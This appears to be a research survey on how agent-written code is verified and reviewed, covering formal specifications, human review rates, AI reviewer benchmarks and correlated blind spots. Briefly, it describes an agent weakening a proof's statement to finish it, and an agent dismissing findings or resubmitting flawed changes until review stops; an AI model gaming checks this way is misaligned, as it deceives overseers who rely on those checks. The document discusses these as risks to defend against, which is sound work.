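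A proof also depends on the software underneath the program. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes fuzzed a compression library that had been proved correct in Lean and found a buffer overflow, which writes data past the end of its allotted memory. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run, which the proof did not cover. Proofs about a complete compiled program require less trust because they don't assume the compiler is free of bugs. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the method but warns that people mean very different things when they call a system formally verified.

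### Whether people would read the specifications

If nobody reads the code, people oversee the specification instead, and they can skim it as easily as a diff. The specification may be long, and an agent may have written it. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs can finish one by weakening the statement it is proving instead of finding the bug. To catch this, a reader would have to notice a missing condition, which is often harder than noticing a wrong one.

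A good specification helps machines find faults. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known logic bugs, which are cases where software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Given only the source code, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them by reviewing the code and 8 by attempting informal proofs of correctness. When researchers also gave it the rule the code should follow, it found 20 by review and 21 by attempting proofs.

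These figures are probably the most that a specification could add, because the researchers already knew about each bug and could supply the rule it broke. A team that writes its specification in advance has to guess which of hundreds of possible rules will matter. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers of verified applications likewise can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use them.

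Supporters of machine verification reply that reading specifications is still a better use of time than reading code. A specification can stay the same while agents rewrite the code many times. Osmani compares reading a 200-line plan with reading the 2,000 lines of code an agent produces from it. The plan can also be wrong, but correcting it before the agents start takes less work than fixing the code later. Monperrus would add that, in practice, code review mostly produces comments on style and small improvements, so a skimmed specification should be compared with a skimmed diff, not an ideal review.

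Theorem's *lf-lean* goes further and argues that people need not write or read a specification for every program. For some kinds of task, they can write a generator once that produces the specification for each new case. Translating a program into another language is an example, because the new version has to behave like the old one. Human effort then stays constant while the amount of verified code grows. Anthropic's work on the 123 libraries had a similar advantage, since "does not crash" means much the same for every program. The shop's shipping and voucher rules do not come from such a generator, because somebody has to decide what the business wants and write it down.

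Teams can also test a specification before relying on it. The simplest way is to plant faults in the program and see whether the specification excludes them. If `return 0` satisfies the rules for discounts, the rules are too weak. The team should also find at least one realistic input that meets every assumption. This check would have exposed the impossible equation 3ˣ = 5. For a model of existing code, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the original program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results.

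Machines can do most of this testing, but they can only plant faults that a person thought of or a model generated. No planted fault would reveal that the shop forgot to decide whether customers can combine vouchers. A person who knows the business might notice the omission if they have time to read the specification, but they also need the authority to send it back.

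## How much human review agent-written changes get and what it catches

The more faults human reviewers catch, the more a team risks by leaving review to machines. Records from companies and public projects show fairly well how often people comment on or approve agents' changes, but they provide much less information about how many faults those people find.

### What review found before coding agents

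*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites classic studies of human-written code in which roughly 75% of review comments concerned maintainability, such as naming, structure and readability. The other quarter or so were about mistakes in what the code does. Those comments could still matter more than the rest, and the studies don't show how many mistakes the reviewers overlooked.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking higher review coverage and participation to better quality after release. Review may have caused some of that difference, but well-run projects probably also test more.

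Silent approvals were common too. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) examined pull requests from five large projects and found that 64.7% had reviews without comments. An "LGTM" ("looks good to me") smell is a superficial review. Manual inspection found it 3.5 times as often in reviews without comments as in reviews with comments. Silently approved pull requests also tended to have more commits added after approval, so the reviewer had approved an earlier version.

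However, the issues behind silently approved changes were not reopened significantly more often. Many of those changes may have been simple and correct. Reopened issues are also a weak measure of faults, because somebody has to notice the fault and connect it to the old issue.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a business software company asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. To study the results, he and his colleagues examined records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set no spending limits on AI coding tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

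Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues call a human review substantive if it includes a human-written comment. The share with a substantive review fell from about 39% to 21%, and silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests.

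These percentages can give the impression that people reviewed less than before, but the total number of changes had tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. Applying the percentages to those totals gives roughly these numbers:

| Human review received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
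| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and silently approved about twice as many. Reviewers apparently had a fixed amount of time for comments and handled the extra load mostly by approving changes without comment.

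Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written changes than with others. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those with the AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the June announcement, AI-labeled changes also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. The company decided which changes got the label, so other differences between the changes may explain part of this. Still, the pattern suggests that review thinned because people ran out of time rather than because they trusted AI's code more.

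Changes that received substantive review also remained slow to merge. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times across the whole company recovered further, but only because more changes bypassed substantive review. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

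This is one company with a strong commitment to AI, many new repositories and a public target. Most companies have probably seen a smaller shift.

### What flat revert rates can and cannot rule out

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and a developer's own share did not rise after they started using AI. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while pull requests of all kinds rose to 1.8 times. He and colleagues did not trace which change each revert undid, so the figures don't show whether AI-written changes were more likely to be reverted.

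The revert rate depends on how many changes are bad, how many of those somebody notices, and how often the team reverts them instead of repairing them. If 3% of changes are bad, people notice 40% of those, and the team reverts half of the ones noticed, the revert rate is 0.03 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.6%. If the share of bad changes doubled and nothing else changed, the revert rate would double to 1.2%. The company's revert rate showed no such jump. A sudden collapse in quality would probably have shown up, because customers report crashes and failed checkouts whether or not anyone has read the code.

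But the revert rate would also stay at 0.6% if the share of bad changes doubled while the share of those that people noticed halved. That could happen with faults that someone reading the code would spot but a customer would not, such as a missing permission check that nobody has exploited yet. Other damage never leads to a revert. If an agent writes a second function to calculate shipping instead of using the existing one, both may work for a year, until somebody changes the threshold in only one.

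He and colleagues found one possible sign of such damage. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests overall, so their share of the total would have risen from about 14% to about 20%. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults that nobody had had time to fix, or new ones that agents introduced, but the company's data can't distinguish between the two. Part of the increase may also reflect how the researchers classified changes, because they relied mainly on titles and AI tools write clearer ones.

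The researchers also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written changes more often. Within seven days of merging an AI-written change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The remaining difference of about 0.3 points is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.78). But that difference and *p*-value imply a margin of error of about two points either way, so AI-written changes could still have needed repair somewhat more often.

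Longer-term comparisons depend heavily on how researchers classify later edits. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) used language models to label edits as corrections or other kinds of change. In the raw labels, the share of corrections was 6.6 percentage points higher for code written by agents under human supervision than for human code. After the researchers adjusted for the models' labelling errors, the share was about 24% for both. It was about the same for code from the agent Devin, with an uncertainty range of about 20% to 29%. These results are reassuring about the mix of later edits, but they don't show how often each kind of code needed editing.

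### Who reviews agents' changes on GitHub

Public repositories let researchers study more projects, but they record less of what people did. Most of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of these pull requests, from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. No review was recorded for 61.4% of them, and another 22.7% had only AI reviews. People visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%.

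This low figure partly reflects which projects use agents. Duma and colleagues found that in repositories where the dataset had pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in 30.1% of agents' changes and 30.8% of people's. In the other repositories, the share for agents' changes works out to about 10%. Some of these may be projects where a developer working with an agent has no colleague to ask for a review.

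In the shared repositories, about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's changes. Such an instruction shows that a person was present, but not that they had evaluated the code. The category for ordinary review comments also includes "thanks" and "LGTM".

Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, used the same 33,596 pull requests and found that projects merged 71.5% of them, or about 24,000. By Duma's count, 20,600 of the pull requests had no recorded review, so at least 11,000, or about 46% of the merged changes, must have merged without one.

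Nachuma and Zibran also found that having at least one review was the strongest correlate of merging. They present this as an association. It does not show that review improved the changes, because reviewers may have chosen ones that already looked worth merging.

### Why the rates differ so much

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged agent pull requests and found reviewer feedback that led to revisions, or commits by a reviewer, in only 15.4%. They also classed 89% of 11,048 closed agent pull requests, from projects with at least 500 stars, as "human-reviewed". That figure seems at first to contradict Duma, but it counts every pull request except the 1,249 they classed as reviewed only by bots, so it appears to include changes on which nobody commented. The excluded pull requests included none of the 2,834 merged ones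 from OpenAI's Codex, although Codex's changes usually merged with little visible discussion.

The definitions account for much of the spread:

| Changes | What counts as human review | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One company, by April 2026 (He and colleagues) | Any human review, even a silent approval | 68% |
| The same company | A comment by a person | 21% |
| Agents' changes, 100 stars or more (Duma and colleagues) | A comment by a person | 15.9% |
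| Agents' changes in shared repositories (Duma and colleagues) | A comment by a person | 30.1% |
| Agents' closed changes, 500 stars or more (Peralta and colleagues) | Anything not classed as bot-only review | 89% |
| Agents' merged changes, read by hand (Peralta and colleagues) | Feedback leading to revisions, or a reviewer's commits | 15.4% |

Duma and colleagues treat a silent approval as no review, because they could not tell whether anybody had read the change. By that rule, 79% of the changes at He's company would lack human review, close to Duma's 84%. If silent approvals count as review, the company's figure drops to 32%. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) used a looser rule that counts a pull request opened by a bot as reviewed if a person merged it. An agent's change would therefore count as reviewed even if the developer who merged it never opened the diff.

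The records also don't show when a developer read the code without commenting on GitHub. A developer may read the whole diff in the agent's session, ask for corrections there, and open the pull request only when satisfied. GitHub then shows a change that merged within minutes without discussion. Nachuma and Zibran report that the median time to a decision was under an hour for Codex's pull requests, 9 hours for Devin's, and 13 hours for GitHub Copilot's. Developers may have made some of the quick decisions after checking the work earlier, and others without checking it at all. Duma and colleagues warn against treating missing comments as proof that nobody looked at the code.

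### What reviewers stop and what gets through

Rejected changes give some idea of what review catches. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected agent pull requests and found clear failures by the agent in 35.7%, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Projects rejected about 37% of the pull requests in the filtered set, so they rejected about 13% of the set for clear failures. That 13% includes failures that automatic tests found, so people's share is smaller, and it leaves out any faults behind the unexplained rejections.

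When reviewers helped get a change merged, they commonly dealt with missing tests, CI settings or project conventions, and less often with the code's core behavior. This resembles the older finding that most review comments concern maintainability.

Nachuma and Zibran read 60 pull requests, and their findings suggest that people also judge design. Of the 30 that were not merged, 10 failed over disagreements about design and 7 because the solution was incomplete. Only 2 failed mainly because the code was incorrect or did not pass CI. The sample is small, and the researchers chose part of it deliberately, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, the findings are evidence against Monperrus's claim that reviewers of single changes rarely judge design.

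In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later fixes to merged changes to find out which problems had got through review. They first searched for bug-fix pull requests that were merged in the same repository within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files, ignoring frequently changed files such as changelogs. Two of the researchers checked 50 pairs of changes to see whether the later one repaired the earlier one, and agreed on 45. They then used a language model to classify the remaining pairs. One of the researchers checked a sample of the results and found that 90% of the fixes the model had identified were real, both for agents' changes and for people's.

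Of 4,505 agent changes that the researchers could follow for the full 30 days, 22.9% had a possible fix and 4.5% had a verified one. Over a shared period used to compare agents with people, 3.68% of agents' changes and 2.34% of people's had a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Because fixes are rare, this means agents' changes were roughly 1.6 times as likely to have one.

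The difference in the shared period is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges, or 1.3 percentage points. This is compatible with the comparison of follow-up fixes by He and colleagues, which had a margin of error of about two percentage points and so could easily have missed a gap that small.

These rates are minimums. They omit fixes that came after 30 days, edited other files or were part of a larger change. They also count only faults that somebody noticed, so closer monitoring of agents' changes could make those changes look worse. The agents' changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then.

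The agent that wrote the change opened 69.6% of the verified fixes, and people opened 27.4%. These figures don't show who found the faults, because a person may have noticed a fault and asked the agent to fix it.

This data doesn't show whether more review made agents' changes safer. Across all projects, changes that later needed a verified fix had spent slightly less time under review and had slightly fewer review items. But within a repository, after adjusting for the number of files, a change with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix. The first result may partly reflect differences between projects. In the second, review is unlikely to have caused the faults, because difficult changes probably attract more discussion and also go wrong more often. This makes it hard to measure the benefit of review from records alone.

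### How reviewers judge agent-written code

*Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking them matching questions about how they review changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. More than three quarters had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They did not review any code for the study. They seem to be the same people whom Rahman and colleagues asked about how much work reviewing takes.

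Most reported being more careful with AI's changes. About 65% started with less trust in them, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving. Their usual reason for approving also changed:

| Answer | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
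| Block a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Respondents used tests more often on AI-written changes than on human-written ones, but less often considered the tests enough. This makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests, since the code and tests can share a misunderstanding. Respondents reported using an average of about three methods for either kind of change. For AI-written changes, they ranked running the code higher among the activities that took their time, and writing feedback lower. If reviewers' practice matches these rankings, they may pass on less knowledge through their comments.

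People may review less carefully than their answers suggest. Here too, the questions about AI came second, which may have exaggerated the differences. At He's company, AI-written changes did take longer to review, which fits the answers. But reasoning through every critical case takes time, and reviewers there approved about half of all changes without comment. They may still have reasoned carefully, but with twice the load they had less time to do so.

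Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, tried to compare the quality of agents' code with reviewers' reactions to it. They had no participants either, and worked from 3,858 pull requests in popular Python projects. For 617 of these, all from the agent-building project crewAI, they measured how closely new functions resembled existing ones. A model turned each function into a vector, a list of numbers representing what the code does. The redundancy score of a pull request was the highest similarity between any new function and any existing one:

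score = max cos(v(*f*), v(*g*)), over all new functions *f* and existing functions *g*

The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Agents seem more likely to write new code when they could reuse existing code, as with the second shipping function in the shop. However, a high score does not prove duplication, and one project may not be typical.

A second model then classified the emotions in people's review comments on the larger set. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's changes more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Huang and colleagues conclude that reviewers miss redundancy because the code looks plausible. Their data doesn't test this directly, because they did not check whether reviewers had pointed out the duplicated functions, which a neutral comment such as "Please use the existing shipping function"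 can do.

*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) tracked participants' eye movements as they checked and repaired faulty code from Copilot. Those who knew that a language model had written the code did better, and they seemed to trace it through the project more often. All 28 participants were students, according to Rahman and colleagues. They also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept single revisions, some of them wrong. Labelling a revision as human or AI work had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was complex. Telling reviewers that an agent wrote a change may therefore help less than simplifying the change.

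### The missing catch rate

The most useful figure would be the share of faults that reviewers catch, but later fixes alone can't show this because they include only faults that reviewers missed. Suppose 1,000 agent changes merge and 45 of them need a fix within a month, as in Takerngsaksiri's study. Reviewers would have caught 10% of the known faults if they had stopped 5 before merging (5 of 50), but 80% if they had stopped 180 (180 of 225).

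Counting review comments doesn't solve this either. Substantive reviews at He's company fell from 39% to 21%, which might have let many more faults through, or only a few more if the changes reviewers stopped commenting on were mostly simple.

Experiments with known faults can measure what share of them reviewers catch. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without help from an automated review. But participants know they are being watched and don't have dozens of other changes waiting. Faults are also usually more common in experiments than at work, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. None of these studies planted faults in agent-written changes and counted how many reviewers caught during an ordinary working week.

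## Whether AI reviewers find what people and AI authors miss

Researchers can measure how many faults an AI reviewer finds more easily than how many a person finds, because they can run the AI on a thousand old changes with known faults. The best AI reviewers now find most of those faults. Researchers have less evidence on how well AI reviewers check code that another AI wrote, or on how people review a change after an AI has commented on it.

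### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer is a single model that is given a diff and asked to find bugs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried this and reported in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) that the model made vague suggestions, flagged syntax errors that did not exist, and recommended adding error handling to functions that already had it.

Cloudflare now runs up to seven agents on a change, with separate instructions for subjects such as security, performance and documentation. The instructions also list what to ignore. For example, the security agent should report exploitable flaws, but not theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. A coordinating agent then removes duplicates, discards findings that look speculative or wrong, checks the source code when unsure, and posts a single comment.

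Wang describes a separate step in Anthropic's reviewer for disproving findings, in which other agents vote on what the first agents report. According to @IT, the reviewer posts a finding only if enough voters agree with it, and leaves out findings that are only about style. The remaining findings appear as comments on the relevant lines, in order of severity. A "Pre-existing" tag marks bugs that the change did not introduce.

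The number of votes required affects both false alarms and missed bugs. Suppose the first agents report 100 possible bugs, of which 40 are real. Three other agents check each one, and each accepts 90% of the real bugs and 20% of the false ones. If their errors are independent, the results are roughly these:

| Rule for posting a finding | Real bugs posted | False findings posted | Share of posted findings that are real |
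|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| At least two of three accept it | 39 | 6 | 86% |
| All three accept it | 29 | 0.5 | 98% |

Under the strictest rule almost every comment is right, but the reviewer discards 11 real bugs.

Cloudflare's median review takes under four minutes, and its average review costs $1.19. In March, Anthropic said its reviews took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25. That price is at least as much as nine minutes of a developer's reading cost in the earlier example. Help Net Security reports that teams can now choose a quick, standard or deep review for each repository.

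### What a low rate of wrong findings shows

Anthropic reported in March that 54% of its pull requests received substantive review comments, up from 16% before it introduced its AI reviewer. The 54% appears to include the AI's own comments, so the increase doesn't show that people read more of the changes. Engineers marked less than 1% of the AI's findings as incorrect.

That second figure measures precision, the share of findings that are right, but does not measure recall, the share of faults that the reviewer finds. If a month's changes contain 100 faults and the reviewer posts 20 findings, all correct, it has still missed 80 faults. The 1% may also be too low, because an engineer who doubts a finding can ignore it without marking it.

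Measuring recall requires a set of known faults. Anthropic has tried its automated review on bugs that had reached production. The review reportedly caught about a third of them, a rate that *The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) lists among the main figures in a company report. These bugs are harder to catch than average because they had already got past whatever tests and reviewers were in place. Catching a third of them would be useful, but a reviewer can miss the other two thirds and still have under 1% of its findings marked wrong.

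Anthropic's figures also suggest that the reviewer finds fewer issues per line in large changes. It averaged 7.5 findings on changes of over 1,000 lines, which is fewer than 7.5 per 1,000 lines. On changes of under 50 lines it averaged 0.5, or more than 10 per 1,000 lines. This may be because large changes contain more routine code, but they may also be harder to review.

### How many known bugs AI reviewers find

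The most detailed test is in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) by Yang, He and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft. They built a benchmark of 1,000 old pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that people later confirmed. In half of them, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the author fixed it before the merge. In the other half, people found the bug only after the merge, and the researchers traced the fix back to the pull request that introduced it.

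Each AI reviewer got the project as it stood at the time, along with the change, its title and its description. It had no general internet access and was not told that there was a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity, and three models from different companies judged whether any of the first five matched the known bug.

| Model | Found, of bugs people caught before the merge | Found, of bugs people missed until later | Average findings per review |
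|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 |

The second-to-last column directly answers part of the question. Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, at an average cost of about $3 per change in the benchmark. Newer models have come out since, so current AI reviewers probably find more.

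Overall, detection rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5, which came out about five months later. Part of this gain comes from longer lists of findings. When only the first finding counts, detection rose from about 36% to 42%. The benchmark does not score the other findings, which could be real bugs or false alarms, so a developer may have to read several wrong comments to reach the right one.

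The benchmark has some errors. The researchers checked 40 of its bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable by a reviewer, so a perfect reviewer might score a little below 100%.

The same models' detection rate fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two very large private repositories at one company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. A reviewer had to know the project, read other files or run the program to find the rest. The difference in visibility accounted for only about a fifth of the drop in detection, and the models may also have lacked specialist knowledge of the company's products.

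In the open-source projects, reviewers found a smaller share of the bugs in large changes, in changes that mixed code, tests and settings, and in bug fixes. Yang and colleagues suggest that someone reviewing a bug fix concentrates on whether it works and pays less attention to what else it might break.

Reviewers often missed bugs in files they had opened. Across the six strongest models, they opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and posted a finding about that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and only about 8% of their steps ran code. Running code can help. When reviewing a change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on them, and found that the code worked for only two of the nine livestream pages it tested.

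Yang and colleagues conclude that teams can leave only narrow, low-consequence changes to machines. Cloudflare likewise says its AI review system does not replace human review. Its AI reviewers struggle to judge whether a change suits the system's design, whether it breaks other programs that depend on it, and whether two operations could interfere if they run at the same time.

### What happens to pull requests that AI reviews

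Studies of public projects cover many more changes than the benchmark, but they measure what happened to the pull requests, not whether the reviewer found the bugs. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' pull requests in the AIDev dataset. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 with comments only from review bots and 68.4% of the 1,176 with comments only from people.

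This does not show that the bots' reviews were worse, because maintainers may have left a pull request to the bots when they weren't interested in the change or had stopped maintaining the project. The share of pull requests still open was twice as high among those with only bot comments, which fits this explanation.

Chowdhury and colleagues also examined the bots' comments on 98 pull requests that projects had closed without merging. In 60% of these, at most 30% of the comments contained words that suggested a serious problem, such as a crash or a security flaw. They conclude that noisy comments contribute to pull requests being abandoned. But they did not calculate the same share for merged pull requests, which might have had just as many noisy comments. A keyword search can also miss a useful comment, such as "this charges shipping at exactly 50 dollars". The most common bot on these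 98 pull requests posts results from GitHub's security scanners, so the figures are not only about language models.

They cite another large study that measured usefulness more directly. Developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from review agents, which were older than the agents in Yang's benchmark.

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. They divided each project's history into three periods: one without generative AI reviewers, one with language models that commented on the diff, and one with agents that could also search the project and run tools. In projects that adopted agents rapidly, the time to a decision fell from 10.4 days per thousand changed lines in the first period to 5.9 in the last. In projects that adopted AI gradually, it fell from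 8.5 to 6.0. Projects that had rapidly adopted the earlier language models saw no significant change.

The study found no consistent improvement in quality, which it measured by warning signs in the review process, not by bugs. These signs include a change of over 500 lines and a decision that takes more than two days. In the agent period, 78% to 86% of pull requests in which agents took part had at least one sign, compared with 71% to 75% of those reviewed only by people.

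Most of this difference comes from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests, which appeared in 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of reviews involving agents. Any AI reviewer that comments on every change will trigger it. Zhong and colleagues treat this as a real risk because relying on one reviewer can narrow what a review covers. That is plausible, but the result doesn't show that more faults got through.

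### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer helps only if it finds faults that the first one missed. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But a fault that is hard for one checker is often hard for the other. If *p* is the share that each misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

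If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%, of faults. Out of 1,000 faults, 120 get past both checkers, compared with 40 if their misses were independent. When the first checker misses a fault, the second also misses it 60% of the time.

Yang's results allow a similar estimate for people and AI. By design, people had caught half of the benchmark's bugs before the merge. Opus 5 caught 71.9%, and together they caught 82.1%, so neither caught the other 17.9%. If their misses were independent, that share would be about 14%. The difference implies a fairly low correlation between their misses, about 0.17. An AI reviewer and a person therefore complement each other well, at least on bugs that somebody eventually found. The benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has noticed yet, and those may be hard for both.

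Two copies of one model might have more in common. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026), a developer who blogs about AI coding, points out that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's account of its process is Claude, which also writes about 90% of the code. paddo asked models to reimplement real changes from an existing project. Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one change, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no company's model passed. paddo tested how models write code, not how they review it, but a model that repeatedly overlooks a requirement when writing may also overlook it when reviewing.

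paddo has other companies' models review changes after Claude. In 29 of 51 such reviews, the second model found at least one serious bug that Claude accepted as real when it checked. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out, and another let one user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

These numbers probably overstate the benefit of using a different company's model. paddo warns that some code changed between the two reviews, that Claude was running at medium effort, and that one large pull request produced 12 of the 29 results. There was also no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs.

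Yang and colleagues compared panels of AI reviewers with a single reviewer. One review by GPT-5.6 Sol found about 57% of the bugs. Combining three reviews by the same model raised this to about 61%, and combining reviews by three different models gave about 60%. Both panels cost about three and a half times as much as the single review. Telling one Sol agent to report its findings more comprehensively raised detection to about 63% and cost slightly less than the original review.

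The mixed panel's result does not rule out model-specific blind spots, because a separate agent merged the three reviews into one list and could have dropped a bug that appeared in only one of them. The experiment does show that combining reviews from different models is not automatically better than asking one model to look harder. A team can test each setup on its own past changes that caused incidents to see what works on its code.

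### Whether AI-written code is harder for AI to review

A direct test would compare how often a model finds the same kinds of fault in code written by people and in code written by AI. Yang and colleagues compared changes by size, purpose and language, among other factors, but not by whether a person or an AI wrote them. The changes date from 2015 to 2026, so many predate coding agents.

Some of the reported failures suggest a risk with AI-written changes. In one change to the web-testing project Selenium, the code did not do what the change's description and a code comment said it should. Every model accepted the change. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 used the faulty line as its example of correct code and checked the rest of the file against it.

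People also write misleading comments, but a coding agent often writes the code, comments, description and tests together, so one misunderstanding can appear in all four. Suppose the agent misreads the shop's request, gives free shipping only on orders of more than 50 dollars, and writes "free shipping on orders over 50 dollars" in the description. The description then matches the code. A reviewing model from a different company could make the same mistake, because nothing in the pull request shows what the shop wanted. The reviewer needs the original request as well as the agent's account of it.

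### How AI reviews affect human reviewers

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, the experiment with 29 professional developers that Yang and colleagues summarise, found that when an AI has already reviewed a change, people tend to focus on the code it commented on. Developers who received an AI review found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones. They did not finish faster or feel more confident. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) take these results as a sign that automated comments can draw attention toward the easier problems.

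The experiment dates from 2024. A current model would point out more of the serious bugs itself, so developers using one might find more of them. But better comments could also increase automation complacency, making developers less likely to search the rest of the change.

Evidence from workplaces is also mixed. In a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, also cited by Yang and colleagues, developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant. On average, pull requests took longer to close after the company introduced the review tool. This is not necessarily a bad result, because fixing real problems takes time.

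In public projects, people often do little after an agent has reviewed a change. Zhong and colleagues looked at the kinds of review in which agents allowed faster decisions. In at least three quarters of these pull requests, an agent posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. In one example, the person could not reproduce the bug but thought the change looked "very reasonable", and the project merged it. The reviewer was open about how little they had checked, but someone who saw only the approval would not know this.

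If people mostly confirm what the AI found, the team loses much of the benefit of having reviewers with different blind spots. In Yang's benchmark, people did better than agents on maintainability but worse on severe bugs and reliability. A team can keep the two reviews more independent by hiding the AI's comments until the person has finished reading. This gives up any time the comments would have saved, so it makes most sense for high-risk changes. For other changes, the team could leave the line-by-line search to the AI and have people check whether the change is needed, fits the design, or duplicates existing code.

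### Reviews that do not end

An AI reviewer and a coding agent can also go through many rounds of review without a person involved. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request on the Claude Code team went through more than 50 review rounds overnight. The case comes from the team's own October report.

A loop like this can arise because open findings block the merge, so the coding agent repairs them and submits a new version, which starts another review. Each repair adds code that may have new bugs, and a model may report different problems each time it reads the same code. Reviewers can also find problems in old code, and InfoQ mentions one that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. If each repair leads to half a new finding on average, six initial findings grow to about 12 in total. At 0.9 new findings per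 repair, the total is 60, and at one or more, the process may never end.

According to paddo, Anthropic's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. paddo had no such limit, and review of one of his pull requests kept finding refund bugs, some of which may have come from the previous round's repairs. Many of the bugs were real, so any findings that remain when the limit is reached should still block the merge. Otherwise a coding agent could get a bad change merged by submitting flawed revisions until the reviewer stops.

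Cloudflare's system reviews each change 2.7 times on average. In repeat reviews, the coordinating agent receives its earlier findings and the developers' replies. If a developer answers "won't fix", the system treats the finding as settled. This works if a person wrote the reply, but an agent could use the same words to dismiss a serious bug in its own code, so only people should be able to dismiss serious findings.

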